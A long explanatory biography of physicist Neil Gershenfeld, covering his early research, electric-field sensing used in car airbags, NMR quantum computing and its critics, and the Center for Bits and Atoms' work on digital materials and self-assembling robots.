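# Neil Gershenfeld: career, research and public views

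## Who is Neil Gershenfeld, and what led him to MIT?

Neil Gershenfeld (born 1959) is an American physicist who studies how information and physical things turn into each other. He has directed the Center for Bits and Atoms (CBA), a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, since its founding in 2001. He also chairs the Fab Foundation, which supports a worldwide network of community workshops called fab labs, and heads the Fab Academy, which teaches people to use the tools in them. Some physicists know him better for his work on small quantum computations in the late 1990s.

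*Scientific American* named Gershenfeld to its list of fifty leaders in science and technology in 2004. The American Physical Society made him a fellow in 2007, as did the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2020, and the National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2023. That year MIT gave his course How to Make (almost) Anything its Irwin Sizer Award, for the most significant improvement to education there. His biography at the MIT Center for Bits and Atoms also lists honorary doctorates from Swarthmore, Strathclyde and Antwerp, and film credits for *Minority Report* and *Big Hero 6*.

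Much of his reputation rests on digital fabrication, which in the plain sense means making objects with machines controlled by a computer. Someone draws a part on a screen, software turns the drawing into a path, and a machine follows the path. A laser cutter burns along it through a sheet of plywood; a milling machine carves the shape out of a block; a 3D printer lays down plastic in layers. The idea is older than its publicity. In a conversation published by Edge, an online magazine, Gershenfeld dates it to 1952, when MIT engineers wired an early computer to a milling machine to make aircraft parts. He counts about twenty such processes in his own shop, and reckons that 3D printing is the best choice for perhaps a fifth of the work. He compares the 3D printer to the microwave oven, which enthusiasts in the 1950s expected to replace the rest of the kitchen. (He also uses "digital fabrication"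 in a more demanding sense, where the material itself comes in standard parts that snap together. That is the subject of much of his laboratory's research.)

### The Bell Labs workshop

As a teenager, Gershenfeld wanted to go to vocational school to learn to weld and fix cars. His parents and teachers told him he was too smart for that, he recalled in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *The Replicator Revolution*. He studied physics at Swarthmore College instead, earned his BA with high honors in 1981, and that September went to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

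Gershenfeld's curriculum vitae lists two periods there, September 1981 to September 1983 and June to December 1984, with nine months at the San Francisco Laser Center in between. His papers from these years show that he was already good with apparatus. They cover a target of laser-pumped lithium, atoms that light knocks off the surface of salt, and a controller for laboratory processes. Another is a short note on an error that textbooks kept repeating in their graphs of the hydrogen atom.

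In his CV, Gershenfeld lists his job at Bell Labs as "technician", but in his CBA biography he is a member of the research staff. He recalls that when he went into the workshop to make things himself, he got union grievances and was told, "No, you're smart, you have to tell somebody else what to do." A union would presumably object more to a scientist at the workbench than to a technician, so his story fits the biography's title a little better.

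Gershenfeld concluded from this that institutions separate thinkers from makers. In the Edge conversation he blames the Renaissance, when, he says, the liberal arts became the route to self-expression and making things became an "illiberal art" that people practiced for money. This history is shaky. The seven liberal arts were a medieval curriculum with ancient roots, Greek and Roman writers already looked down on manual trades, and Renaissance painters and sculptors put a good deal of effort into arguing that their own work belonged among the liberal arts. But his complaint doesn't depend on when the separation began. People who aren't allowed to use a machine tend not to find out what it can do, and two decades later the fab labs were a way to give them access.

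### Chaos, and a contest in forecasting

From January 1985 to January 1990 Gershenfeld was at Cornell, where Watt Webb supervised his doctorate in applied physics. He built thermometers for very low temperatures and high magnetic fields, but his thesis was titled *Representation of Chaos*.

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, yet two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes, so that its behavior looks random. The experimenter has a further problem. The system may have many interacting variables (in a heated fluid, the speed and temperature at every point) while the instrument records only one of them, *x*. Around 1980 physicists and mathematicians found a way around this. At each moment *t*, bundle the present reading with earlier ones:

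$$\big(x(t),\; x(t-\tau),\; x(t-2\tau),\; \dots,\; x(t-(m-1)\tau)\big)$$

Here τ is a fixed delay and *m* is the number of readings in the bundle. Each bundle is a point in a space of *m* dimensions, and over time the point traces a curve. The Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that if *m* is more than twice the dimension of the region in which the real system moves, then for almost any choice of measured quantity the curve is a smoothly deformed copy of the real motion. Intuitively, the hidden variables affect the measured one, so its history contains information about them.

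A deformed copy is good enough for forecasting, which involves finding past moments when the bundle resembled the current one and seeing what came next. The copy also helps distinguish chaos from noise, because a chaotic signal with few variables stays on a thin structure in the space, while noise spreads out and fills it. However, the amount of data needed grows very steeply with the number of dimensions. Gershenfeld addressed measurement on high-dimensional systems in a 1992 paper.

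By then he was a Junior Fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, which lets young scholars choose their own work. He held the post from September 1989 to July 1992. The field had many forecasting methods, but their inventors had mostly tested them on their own favorite data. So Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend, a physicist who worked on neural networks, ran an open competition through the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. In 1991 they released six data sets: the pulsing light of a laser, the heartbeat and breathing of a sleeping patient, the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the dollar, a computer-generated series, the brightness of a white dwarf star, and Bach's last, unfinished fugue. They held back the continuation of each one except the fugue, which had none.

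For the laser, entrants received 1,000 measurements and had to predict the next 100. Eric Wan won with a neural network that took delayed values of the signal as its input. Tim Sauer came second by applying the reconstruction idea directly, fitting simple linear rules to neighboring points in the space of bundles. This result was slightly uncomfortable for a physicist, since the model that forecast better was harder to interpret. The two organizers later edited a book subtitled *Forecasting the Future and Understanding the Past*, and forecasting and understanding do seem to be separate tasks.

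### A cello for Yo-Yo Ma

The same mathematics applies to a violin or a cello. Someone who records both the bowing and the sound can try to fit a model that predicts the sound from the bowing. Gershenfeld and his students published several papers of this kind between 1998 and 2000. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine, the aim of his work with the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was an instrument that could rival a Stradivarius. That first required measuring the bowing without getting in the player's way.

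Science News' *Sixth Sense* recounts that in 1991 Gershenfeld and Tod Machover, a composer at the MIT Media Lab, built Yo-Yo Ma a "hypercello", whose electronics let a computer follow the playing and add sounds of its own. Some of the technique came through Bell Labs, where Gershenfeld had got to know Max Mathews and Bob Boie, who made an electronic baton that a computer could track through the air. Gershenfeld was still at Harvard when he worked with Machover on the hypercello, and he joined MIT in July 1992.

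The Media Lab was an odd place for a physicist. It had opened in 1985 to work on computers and media, and it depended on corporate money. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, said in *Russell D. Hoffman Interviews Dr. Nicholas Negroponte* (1995) that some 140 companies paid to "join a club", while the faculty and students chose the projects. IBM would have been a more obvious choice. It had paid for Gershenfeld's graduate fellowship, and its researchers Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett had worked out much of the physics of computation, a subject Gershenfeld was also taking up.

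Gershenfeld's later remarks suggest why he preferred MIT. In the Edge conversation he calls it "a safe place for strange people", where pedigree counts for little and everyone keeps moving on. He praises the old Bell Labs for being merciless in the same way. By contrast, he says the Rowland Institute, which Edwin Land of Polaroid set up with the best people and equipment, produced almost nothing because nobody left. He was explaining the choice long after it had worked out, however, and the simplest reason may be that he could use tools at the Media Lab without anyone filing a grievance.

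### From the bow to the airbag

An electrode on the cello gave off a weak alternating electric field, a conductor on the bow picked it up, and the strength of the signal gave the bow's position. The player's hand also disturbed the field. MIT News' January 1997 article *Chair research yields boon for infants* traces the group's interest in fields and the body to the work with Ma. Science News dates the puzzling readings a little later, to 1993, when Gershenfeld, the physicist Joseph Paradiso and others were making a wireless violin bow. Either way, the group began to measure the disturbance instead of treating it as a nuisance.

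A person who enters such a field can weaken or strengthen the signal at the receiving electrode. A body with a good path to the ground absorbs part of the field, so less of it reaches the receiver. If the person is close to the transmitting electrode, the body couples to it and acts as an antenna, and the signal grows as a hand comes near. With several electrodes, each pair gives a different reading, and together the readings give some information about the person's position and size.

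Joshua Smith's doctoral thesis in Gershenfeld's group was about turning those readings into a picture. This is harder than producing a medical CT scan, because X-rays pass through the patient in nearly straight lines, while an electric field bends around whatever is in it, so the object being located also changes the field. Smith simplified the mathematics enough for a computer to do it in reasonable time. The images are still blurry, but Smith says such a device can locate the center of a hand to within millimeters.

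In August 1994 Teller, of the magicians Penn and Teller, tried out a prototype chair for a stage trick at the lab, as a video on an MIT Media Lab page shows. An electrode in the seat cushion turned the sitter into an antenna, sensors around the chair tracked the hands and feet, and a computer converted the movements into music. Paradiso, Gershenfeld and Ed Hammond built the hardware. On stage, Penn played a solo by waving his limbs, explained to the audience how the chair worked, and remarked how useful such a device would have been for detecting ghosts a hundred years earlier, according to *The Sensor Chair*. A mock séance followed.

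Philip Rittmueller, who worked on automotive electronics at NEC, read about the experiments in *Wired* and visited that fall. Airbags were saving adults but sometimes killing small children, and he had found no good way for a car to detect who was in the seat. He and the chair's designers started sketching on the spot. In the version for cars, electrodes in the seat emit a weak field. A controller uses the signals to determine who is sitting there and how close they are to the airbag, and it stops the airbag from firing when it shouldn't. Gershenfeld was expecting twins during part of the project, which he said gave him a special interest in it.

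In 1997 Rittmueller thought carmakers might have the system in the 1999 or 2000 model years, and he was right. It was first used for side airbags, and The Auto Channel's *SeatSentry Offers Most Advanced Step in Children's Automobile Safety* (1999) reports it as standard equipment in the 1999 Acura 3.5 RL. By 2006 Elesys, formerly NEC's car-electronics business, was producing a front-seat version for General Motors, according to The Auto Channel (2006). But when American rules began to require front airbags to distinguish large occupants from small ones, most manufacturers used mechanical weight sensors.

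Gershenfeld has put the resulting business at $100 million a year. Science News gives no revenue for it, so the figure rests on his word, but it is possible in a good year. At an assumed $50 a seat, it would take two million cars a year. Honda and General Motors together sold far more than that, though only some of their models had the system. Motorola also made a chip for electric-field sensing with the MIT and NEC groups, starting in 2002, and its spin-off Freescale soon said it had shipped "millions".

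### Things That Think

A research consortium called Things That Think sponsored the airbag work. Gershenfeld founded the consortium with Machover, Paradiso and Michael Hawley, a computer scientist and concert-level pianist. It began officially on October 10, 1995, the Media Lab's tenth birthday, as a five-year program with about forty companies. The Independent's *Pull on your shoes and boot up*, from 1996, lists Philips, Siemens, Microsoft, Compaq, Nike and Lego among them. The founders planned to move computing out of the PC and into ordinary objects, which would need sensors, a way to communicate with each other, and some ability to work out what people wanted from them.

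In the launch's main demonstration, two men sat on stage with small computers under their feet. When they shook hands, the contents of a business card passed from one computer to the other through their bodies. Thomas Zimmerman had devised the method, which also grew out of the electric-field work. Negroponte said it carried 100,000 bits per second, using currents smaller than those from a Walkman headset. Usborne (1995), in *Why the brave new world of chips is child's play*, was somewhat impatient with the launch. He saw the point of the handshake but not of shoes that would pick up the evening news from the carpet and pass it on to the wearer's wallet.

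Other projects put computing into textiles and furniture, and Gershenfeld and his colleagues published papers on both in 2000. In a 1998 paper, Gershenfeld, Paradiso and two students measured how much electricity a shoe can harvest from walking. The materials that fitted comfortably into a sole produced milliwatts, which was enough to power a radio tag but far too little for the wearable computer described in the publicity.

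Gershenfeld made the general case in his book *When Things Start to Think* (1999). Brown (1999), in *Have my shoe talk to your refrigerator*, summed up the book's ideal as a world in which the computer leaves the desk and disappears into everything else, so people can forget about it. Gershenfeld's own model was a mature tool, such as a pen or a piano, where nobody can separate the mechanism from how it is used.

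A fair number of the consortium's predictions came true, though seldom in the form its members imagined. Door locks that recognize a face are on sale. Watches measure the pulse, as Negroponte suggested in 1995, and wireless earphones are more or less the talking earrings. Glasses that show messages exist, though most people don't own a pair. Carpets did not become the wiring of the home, because radio got cheap. Body networks did not catch on either, and people who want to swap contact details hold two phones together. The forecast was mainly wrong about the phone. An article in The Independent suggested that computers in clothing might make laptops, mobile phones and pagers obsolete, but only pagers disappeared. The computer did leave the desk, as Gershenfeld wanted, but it moved into a phone that people seldom forget about for long.

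In 2004 Gershenfeld published "The Internet of Things" in *Scientific American* with Raffi Krikorian and Danny Cohen, one of the engineers behind the early Internet. Kevin Ashton, then at Procter & Gamble, had already used the name in 1999. The three argued that a lamp and its switch should each use the Internet's own protocol, in a slow, cheap version they called Internet 0, so that the two could work together without a central computer controlling them.

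The industry mostly built something different from the design in the 2004 article. In the Edge conversation, Gershenfeld complains that much of what is called the Internet of things is a "Bitnet of things", after a rival network that the Internet outlived, made up of "dumb devices connected to central sites you can't control". In 2016, for example, Nest, which belonged to Google's parent company Alphabet, switched off the servers for the Revolv home hub, and the hubs stopped working. The Matter standard, which Apple, Amazon, Google and others released in 2022, is fairly close to the 2004 design. It runs on the Internet protocol and lets devices in a house communicate directly with each other.

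## What did he contribute to quantum computing?

Gershenfeld traces his work on quantum computing to a search for cheap anti-theft tags for shops. A tag that costs almost nothing can't hold much of a chip, so its material has to respond recognizably to the radio signal at the shop door. His curriculum vitae is consistent with this account, listing papers from the late 1990s on tags made from smart materials and on a reader for both anti-theft and identification tags.

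The search led him to atomic nuclei. Many nuclei have a spin, which makes them act like tiny magnets, and in a strong magnetic field they respond to radio waves at sharply defined frequencies. Two nuclei in the same molecule also affect each other, so the response of one depends on which way the other points. This proved useless for tags, presumably because the signal is very faint and requires a magnet that would be impractical in a shop. But it can be used to make a logic gate, because an operation on one nucleus can depend on the state of the other.

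Gershenfeld could consult Bennett and David DiVincenzo at IBM, Peter Shor at AT&T and Seth Lloyd at MIT. Lloyd and DiVincenzo had already written about the promise of nuclear spins for computing and the main obstacle to using them. Gershenfeld worked most closely with Isaac Chuang, a young physicist from Stanford who soon moved to IBM. Things That Think, the consortium for connected objects, helped pay for the work.

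### Computing with a liquid

In *Bulk Spin-Resonance Quantum Computation* (1997), Gershenfeld and Chuang proposed using a liquid at room temperature as a quantum computer. Shor had found a way in 1994 for such a computer to break large numbers into prime factors far faster than any known method on an ordinary machine. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and *n* qubits take 2ⁿ numbers to describe. Stray contact with the surroundings ruins the combination, yet the operator still has to control the qubits. By contrast with the liquid, the most successful machine of the time had two qubits in a single beryllium ion, which its builders held in a trap and cooled to its lowest energy.

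Their tool was nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. Each molecule is one computer and its nuclei are the qubits. A spin along the magnetic field can represent 0 and a spin against it 1. The electrons around a nucleus shield it slightly from the field, by an amount that depends on its place in the molecule. Two hydrogen nuclei may therefore both resonate near 200 million cycles per second but differ by a few thousand, which is enough for a radio pulse to turn one without turning the other.

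To run a two-qubit gate, the operator uses a pulse to tip one nucleus onto its side, then waits. The nucleus circles the field slightly faster or slower depending on whether its neighbor points up or down. After a few milliseconds, it points in opposite directions in the two cases. A second pulse then returns it to its starting position in one case and turns it upside down in the other. This is the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit only if the other has a certain value. Combined with turns of single spins, it can build any quantum computation. When the operator doesn't want the interaction, a half-turn pulse cancels it by making it run backwards.

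The obstacle was the starting point. A quantum algorithm has to begin in a known state, but in a warm liquid the nuclei pointing one way outnumber the others by only about one in a million. Gershenfeld and Chuang found a way to make the randomness invisible. They wrote the average state of the molecules, each with *N* spins, as

$$\rho = \frac{I}{2^N} + \rho_\Delta$$

The first term describes a perfectly even mixture of all 2ᴺ arrangements of the spins, and the second is the small deviation from it. A sequence of gates *U* changes ρ into

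$$U\rho U^\dagger = \frac{I}{2^N} + U\rho_\Delta U^\dagger$$

so the even mixture stays even. It also gives no signal, since for every nucleus pointing one way another points the opposite way. The instrument therefore picks up only the deviation. Suppose that molecules with two spins have a share of ¼ + 3α in one state and ¼ − α in each of the other three, where α is about a millionth. The excess, 4α, then produces the same signal as a small sample in which every molecule started in the same state. Physicists call this a pseudo-pure state.

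In an untreated sample, more than one state has a population that differs from the average. Gershenfeld and Chuang proposed using some of the spins as labels. Pulses rearrange the populations so that, among the molecules whose label spins point a certain way, only one state has a population that differs from the average. Vandersypen, Yannoni and colleagues (1999) first used this method in a computation, on a molecule with three spins, in *Realization of effective pure states for bulk quantum computation*.

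David Cory, Amr Fahmy and Timothy Havel, working at MIT and Harvard, developed NMR computing independently and also published in 1997. They prepared the state with magnetic fields that vary across the tube. Gershenfeld and Chuang submitted their paper in September 1996, and by the time it appeared they could cite the other group's paper as in press. The two groups deserve equal credit for the basic idea.

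The readout was also a problem, because an NMR machine measures only the average over some 10²³ molecules. Shor's algorithm gives a random fraction *c/r* in which only *r* matters, and the average of many such fractions is useless. Gershenfeld and Chuang addressed this by putting the remaining arithmetic into the program, so that each molecule's result is already *r* before measurement.

### Searching a list of four

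In *Experimental Implementation of Fast Quantum Searching* (1998), Chuang, Gershenfeld and Mark Kubinec, a chemist at Berkeley, put the scheme into practice with half a milliliter of chloroform solution. Chloroform has one hydrogen and one carbon atom, whose nuclei served as the two qubits. The team bought chloroform made with carbon-13 because ordinary carbon nuclei have no spin. To get a pseudo-pure state, they ran each computation three times, cycled the three unwanted populations between runs, and added the results so that those populations evened out.

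They ran a search algorithm by Lov Grover of Bell Labs. In the search problem, one of four items is marked, and the only way to find it is to query a function that recognizes it. Checking the items one by one takes one query a quarter of the time, two another quarter, and three the remaining half (after three misses, the marked item must be the fourth), for an average of 2.25.

Grover's method needs one query to find the marked item among four. The qubits start in an equal combination of all four items, each with an amplitude of ½. The query flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, so the amplitudes become ½, ½, ½ and −½, with a mean of ¼. The next step reflects each amplitude *a* about the mean, replacing it with 2 × ¼ − *a*. The three unmarked items go to 0 and the marked one goes to 1, so a measurement is certain to find it.

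If the rounds continue, the answer fades and then returns every third round. Chuang and colleagues followed this cycle for seven rounds, which took less than 35 milliseconds. The measured states differed from theory by between 7% and 44%, mostly because the magnetic field was uneven, but the pattern was clear. The algorithm's advantage is measured in queries rather than seconds. The experimenters had built the marked item into the radio pulses, so the search didn't tell them anything new. The experiment's purpose was to show that the algorithm ran as it should, and it did.

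The MIT Center for Bits and Atoms credits Gershenfeld and his colleagues with "the first significant quantum computations", but they had rivals. In *Implementation of a Quantum Algorithm to Solve Deutsch's Problem* (1998), Jones and Mosca at Oxford used two hydrogen nuclei in cytosine, one of the bases of DNA, to find out whether a function gives the same output for 0 and for 1. An ordinary computer has to evaluate the function twice to do this, while a quantum computer needs only one evaluation. They released the result in January 1998 and called it the first quantum algorithm to succeed on any physical system. Chuang, Vandersypen and colleagues submitted a solution to the same problem, *Experimental realization of a quantum algorithm* (1998), on January 19.

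Chuang, Gershenfeld and Kubinec submitted their paper on running Grover's search in chloroform on November 21, 1997, and it was published on April 13, 1998. Winters had already mentioned the work in *The Year in Science*, a roundup of 1997 in *Discover*, though he wrote of seven telephone numbers instead of four items. Jones, Mosca and Hansen, who ran Grover's search in cytosine, noted in *Implementation of a Quantum Search Algorithm* that the chloroform version had come out since they first submitted their paper.

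So Gershenfeld's team has the better claim to the first complete quantum algorithm, by about two months. The word "significant" is needed, though, because physicists using trapped ions had demonstrated a quantum logic gate in 1995.

### The shrinking signal

Gershenfeld and Chuang gave the method's main limitation in their first paper. For a molecule with *n* spins, the usable signal is proportional to

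$$\frac{n}{2^n}$$

The *n* appears because each spin contributes its own slight bias. But each spin also doubles the number of arrangements, and the pseudo-pure state uses the excess in only one of them. The value is 0.5 for two spins, about 0.01 for ten and about 0.00002 for twenty.

The chloroform signal was typically more than 10,000 times as strong as the noise, but with twenty spins, the same sample and instrument would give a signal weaker than the noise. Averaging repeated runs helps, but it reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so each additional spin requires nearly four times as many runs. The extra runs soon take as much time as the quantum algorithm saves.

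The 1997 paper was a little optimistic on this point. It estimated that a ten-qubit calculation in a molecule of fifteen spins would have about a hundredth of the signal of a single spin. Its formula gives less than a thousandth for fifteen spins, and roughly a hundredth for ten. The paper did describe going beyond about ten qubits as an open problem. Warren Warren, a chemist at Princeton, pressed the objection in *Science* later that year.

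In principle, lining up the spins before starting, for example with laser light, could avoid the signal loss without freezing the liquid, because the loss comes from the randomness of the sample. Gershenfeld also worked on the apparatus. In 2000 he published "Towards a Table-Top Quantum Computer" with Yael Maguire and Edward Boyden, and in 2007 he, Maguire, Chuang and a colleague described a probe that detects NMR signals from extremely small samples. But a better detector improves the signal only by a fixed factor, and adding a few more spins cancels the gain.

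### Was it quantum?

A second, more embarrassing objection was that the NMR experiments up to then had contained no entanglement, as Braunstein, Caves and colleagues (1998) proved in *Separability of very noisy mixed states and implications for NMR quantum computing*. Particles are entangled when their joint state can't be described as a mixture of cases in which each particle has a state of its own. Many physicists regard entanglement as the source of a quantum computer's power.

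They wrote the state of the sample as a fraction ε of the desired state and a fraction 1 − ε of pure randomness. For two qubits, they then expressed it as a mixture of 36 unentangled states. Complete randomness gives each of these a weight of 1/36. An entangled state needs some negative weights, which make no sense as probabilities, but none can be lower than −14/36. In the combination, the randomness outweighs the negative part whenever

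$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{36} - \frac{14\,\varepsilon}{36} \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac{1}{15}$$

In the experiments ε was about 0.00001, thousands of times too small. The safe region shrinks as qubits are added, but Braunstein and colleagues could rule out entanglement up to about 14 qubits, and couldn't guarantee it at any number. They suggested that the experiments were simulations of quantum computations, while stressing that they had not proved this. (Cory and Havel had chosen a more cautious word early on, and wrote of "emulating" a quantum computer.)

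The gates might be quantum even if the states are not. Two of the six critics, Schack and Caves, addressed this possibility in *Classical model for bulk-ensemble NMR quantum computation*. They tried to account for the gates as well, by treating the spins as ordinary spinning tops whose directions change with certain probabilities. Their model reproduced every three-qubit experiment done by then, but it could not explain at least one two-qubit experiment. After a few entangling gates, its signal also fell exponentially with each further gate, which does not happen in quantum theory. They conceded that in small NMR computers the quantum part may lie in avoiding this loss of signal.

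Noah Linden and Sandu Popescu, who were also among the six, showed in *Good dynamics versus bad kinematics. Is entanglement needed for quantum computation?* that for a large class of algorithms, including Shor's, a noisy pseudo-pure state can't give an exponential speedup without entanglement. But entanglement isn't sufficient, because with enough noise the computation still takes exponential resources. This is again the problem of the shrinking signal, which seems to be the more serious of the two objections.

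A noisy sample can still be useful. Emanuel Knill and Raymond Laflamme showed in 1998 that a single well-prepared qubit, together with many random ones, can solve certain problems for which nobody knows a fast classical method. The chloroform experiment tested control, meaning whether people could compile a quantum program into pulses and get the predicted result. They could, whether or not the qubits were entangled.

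### From research to teaching lab

In their first paper, Gershenfeld and Chuang proposed factoring 15 as a demonstration, using six qubits in a molecule of nine spins. Chuang's group at IBM and Stanford factored 15 in 2001 with seven spins, using some shortcuts available for such a small number. Gershenfeld was not a coauthor. Qubit Zoo, an online catalog of experiments, lists an NMR system with twelve qubits in 2006, but by then it was clear that NMR would not lead to a large quantum computer.

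NMR techniques remained in use longer than NMR hardware. Vandersypen and Chuang (2005), in *NMR techniques for quantum control and computation*, called NMR the "workhorse" of experiments on quantum protocols and collected its methods for people working with other systems. Shaped pulses and methods for cancelling unwanted interactions are now common on other kinds of qubit. By 2005, Chuang was at the Center for Bits and Atoms, which he had helped found.

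The larger machines that followed use superconducting circuits, trapped ions or neutral atoms. Gershenfeld and Chuang had thought that isolating and cooling a few quantum objects was unlikely to be a practical route to many qubits. They were right that NMR would factor 15 sooner than an ion trap, which did so only in 2016, but wrong about which approach would scale to more qubits. They had also hoped that simple materials would make quantum computing widely accessible, which happened to a modest extent. MIT offers the experiment to its students, and in *NMR Quantum Information Processing*, Ng (2012) reports repeating the Grover search in chloroform there.

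## What is the Center for Bits and Atoms, and what has its research achieved?

MIT announced the Center for Bits and Atoms on November 27, 2001, and counted the work on nuclear spins among the results that had led to it. The National Science Foundation, the main US agency for basic science, provided $13.75 million, according to MIT News' *NSF awards $13.75M to MIT Media Lab*, and Gershenfeld, then an associate professor, became director. His early colleagues from other fields were Isaac Chuang, his partner in the quantum computing work, Joseph Jacobson, who had co-invented the electronic ink used in e-readers, and Scott Manalis, who made tiny instruments that later weighed single living cells.

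In the Edge conversation, Gershenfeld describes the grant proposal as a request for "one of anything to make anything". Universities usually keep such machines in separate departments, which is awkward for a project with both very small and very large parts, so the MIT Center for Bits and Atoms put them together. The center lists electron microscopes and focused ion beams for nanometer-scale structures, and lasers for somewhat larger ones. The founding plan also included chemistry and biology labs, and halls high enough to assemble big objects.

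*Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) found that Gershenfeld met Epstein, a convicted sex offender, during three campus visits in 2013 and accepted an invitation to dinner at Epstein's New York home. The report lists ten donations from Epstein to MIT, none earmarked for Gershenfeld's work.

Some of the center's results are hard to assign to any one department. In 2007 Gershenfeld and his student Manu Prakash made logic gates out of bubbles. A bubble in a narrow channel represents a bit, and it obstructs the flow, which changes the way another bubble turns at a junction. The bubbles can also carry chemicals, so one device can both compute and handle materials. But the center is best known for research on building things from standard parts.

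### What makes a material digital

Gershenfeld starts his argument with telephones. A voice sent as a wave picks up noise along the wire, and the receiver can't fully separate the two. Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Labs, showed that when a message is sent as symbols and the noise stays below a threshold, a modest increase in the resources used for each symbol reduces errors exponentially.

A simple case is to send each bit three times and take the majority. If each copy goes wrong with probability *p*, the vote goes wrong only when at least two copies do:

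$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If *p* is 1 in 100, the result is about 3 in 10,000. Five copies bring it to about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair cuts it roughly thirtyfold. If *p* is above one half, voting makes errors more likely. John von Neumann later applied the same reasoning to computers with unreliable components.

Gershenfeld says fabrication never went through this change. The design for a 3D print is digital, but the machine squirts out plastic, and nothing in the plastic corrects a badly placed bead. He contrasts this with a child building a Lego tower. The bricks set the geometry when they snap together, so the tower comes out straighter than the child's hands could make it, and it can grow taller than the child. Bricks of different materials fit each other, and the child can take them apart and reuse them.

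Living cells were the first to build things from a fixed set of parts. The ribosome makes proteins by adding one amino acid at a time from a set of twenty. Gershenfeld gives an error rate of about 1 in 100 for chemicals mixed in a laboratory, 1 in 10,000 for proteins and 1 in 100 million for copied DNA, which gets an additional round of correction. Because errors accumulate along a chain, a rate of 1 in 100 would leave fewer than 2% of the copies of a 400-amino-acid protein free of mistakes, while 1 in 10,000 leaves 96%. Biologists usually put the final error rate for DNA even lower, at one in a billion or less.

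He thinks that roughly twenty kinds of part would also be enough to build most modern technology. An electronics catalog may list 500,000 kinds of resistor, but all of them could be made from conducting, resistive and insulating pieces.

The comparison with Shannon only partly holds. Snapping two bricks together corrects placement errors, but it doesn't correct errors in the bricks themselves. If each of a hundred bricks is a hundredth of a millimeter too long, the row will be a millimeter too long, however carefully it is built. A telephone relay can restore a symbol perfectly before sending it on, but nothing in a row of bricks restores the correct length. The exponential improvement applies to mistakes such as a missing part or a part in the wrong place. For geometry, the advantage is that a factory can make small parts accurately and an imprecise machine can then assemble them.

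### A very light lattice

In *Reversibly Assembled Cellular Composite Materials* (2013), Kenneth Cheung and Gershenfeld applied the idea to carbon fiber. Aircraft makers like the material because it is stiff and light, but each large component needs its own mold, as well as heat and pressure to set the resin. Cheung and Gershenfeld replaced the large component with many small, identical crosses. The fibers run straight along each arm and loop around a hole at the end, where the load is greatest. Four holes line up at each joint, and a clip through them holds the parts together. The crosses form an open lattice of octahedra that touch at their corners, and the lattice can be taken apart by removing the clips.

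The material weighed 7.2 milligrams per cubic centimeter, about six times as much as air. Its stiffness was 12.3 megapascals, more than ten times that of any other ultralight material on record. That is about as stiff as rubber, so the achievement is its stiffness relative to its weight.

Much of the lattice's stiffness at low density comes from its geometry. The struts in an ordinary foam bend under load, so a foam with a tenth of the density has about a hundredth of the stiffness. At very low densities, the loss of stiffness is often a thousandfold. When enough struts meet at each joint of a lattice, a load mostly stretches or compresses them along their length, and a lattice with a tenth of the density keeps close to a tenth of the stiffness.

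The obvious worry was that thousands of joints would add too much weight. Cheung and Gershenfeld wrote the density of the lattice, as a fraction of the density of the solid material, as

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho_s} = C_m\left(\frac{t}{l}\right)^2 + C_c\left(\frac{t}{l}\right)^3$$

where *t* is the thickness of a strut, *l* is its length and the two constants depend on the geometry. The first term is the struts and the second is the joints. If the struts become half as thick for their length, their share falls to a quarter and that of the joints to an eighth. Joints are therefore expensive in a dense lattice and cheap in a very light one.

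The lattice also broke gradually, whereas a conventional composite tends to fail all at once. By mixing stiff and flexible crosses, the two researchers could choose whether a column would shorten evenly or buckle to one side. Around 2014 Gershenfeld spoke of working with the aerospace industry on "printers of jumbo jets". That work has not produced a jumbo jet, but people have since assembled such lattices by hand into boats, vehicles and wings that change shape.

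### Robots made of their own bricks

Assembling thousands of parts by hand is tedious, and a factory robot large enough to reach all of an airplane is expensive. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes small robots designed to climb over a structure as they build it. The robots are made largely of the same parts as the structure.

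The basic part is a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. It is an open frame about ten centimeters across, weighing 65 grams. Its faces are circuit boards with a plastic layer. Magnets hold neighboring voxels together, and spring-loaded pins carry power and data between them. Other modules contain a battery and controller, an elbow, a wrist or a gripper. The simplest robot moves like an inchworm, holding the lattice with one gripper while it swings a second forward, and carries a voxel with a third. Because it always stands on a known point of the lattice, it doesn't need an elaborate system to measure its position.

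A robot that assembles a copy of itself has to build outward from a module that a gripper anchors to the lattice. It can't build the copy lying flat and then stand it up, because the magnets would hold the copy down. The robot's gripper can hold plain voxels, battery modules and elbows, but not wrists or other grippers. To place a wrist or gripper, the robot picks up a part it can hold, pushes it against the wrist or gripper until the two connect, and places them as one piece.

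The reason to go to this trouble is speed. Suppose one robot builds a cube with *n* voxels along each side and fetches every voxel from the same corner. A voxel at position (*x*, *y*, *z*) takes 2(*x* + *y* + *z*) steps there and back, and the whole cube takes

$$3n^3(n+1)$$

steps. For a cube with 64 voxels to a side, that is 51 million steps, or about 19 months at one step a second. Doubling the side gives eight times as many voxels but nearly sixteen times as much work, since the trips also get longer. If the number of robots grows with the side of the cube, doubling the side takes only eight times as long. Adding larger robots, which carry whole blocks of voxels in one trip, reduces this to four times. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues found that only this combination sped up with size in roughly the way that protein building does in living things.

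These are calculations, however. The larger robots were concept drawings, and the plan relies on a central computer that assigns every task and route.

*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025) focused more on building furniture-sized objects that could stand up. An early inchworm system from the center had relied on magnets and a steel table, and its structures couldn't bear much load on their own. A later system developed at NASA placed hundreds of voxels but needed three complicated kinds of robot, including one that crawled inside the lattice to fasten it.

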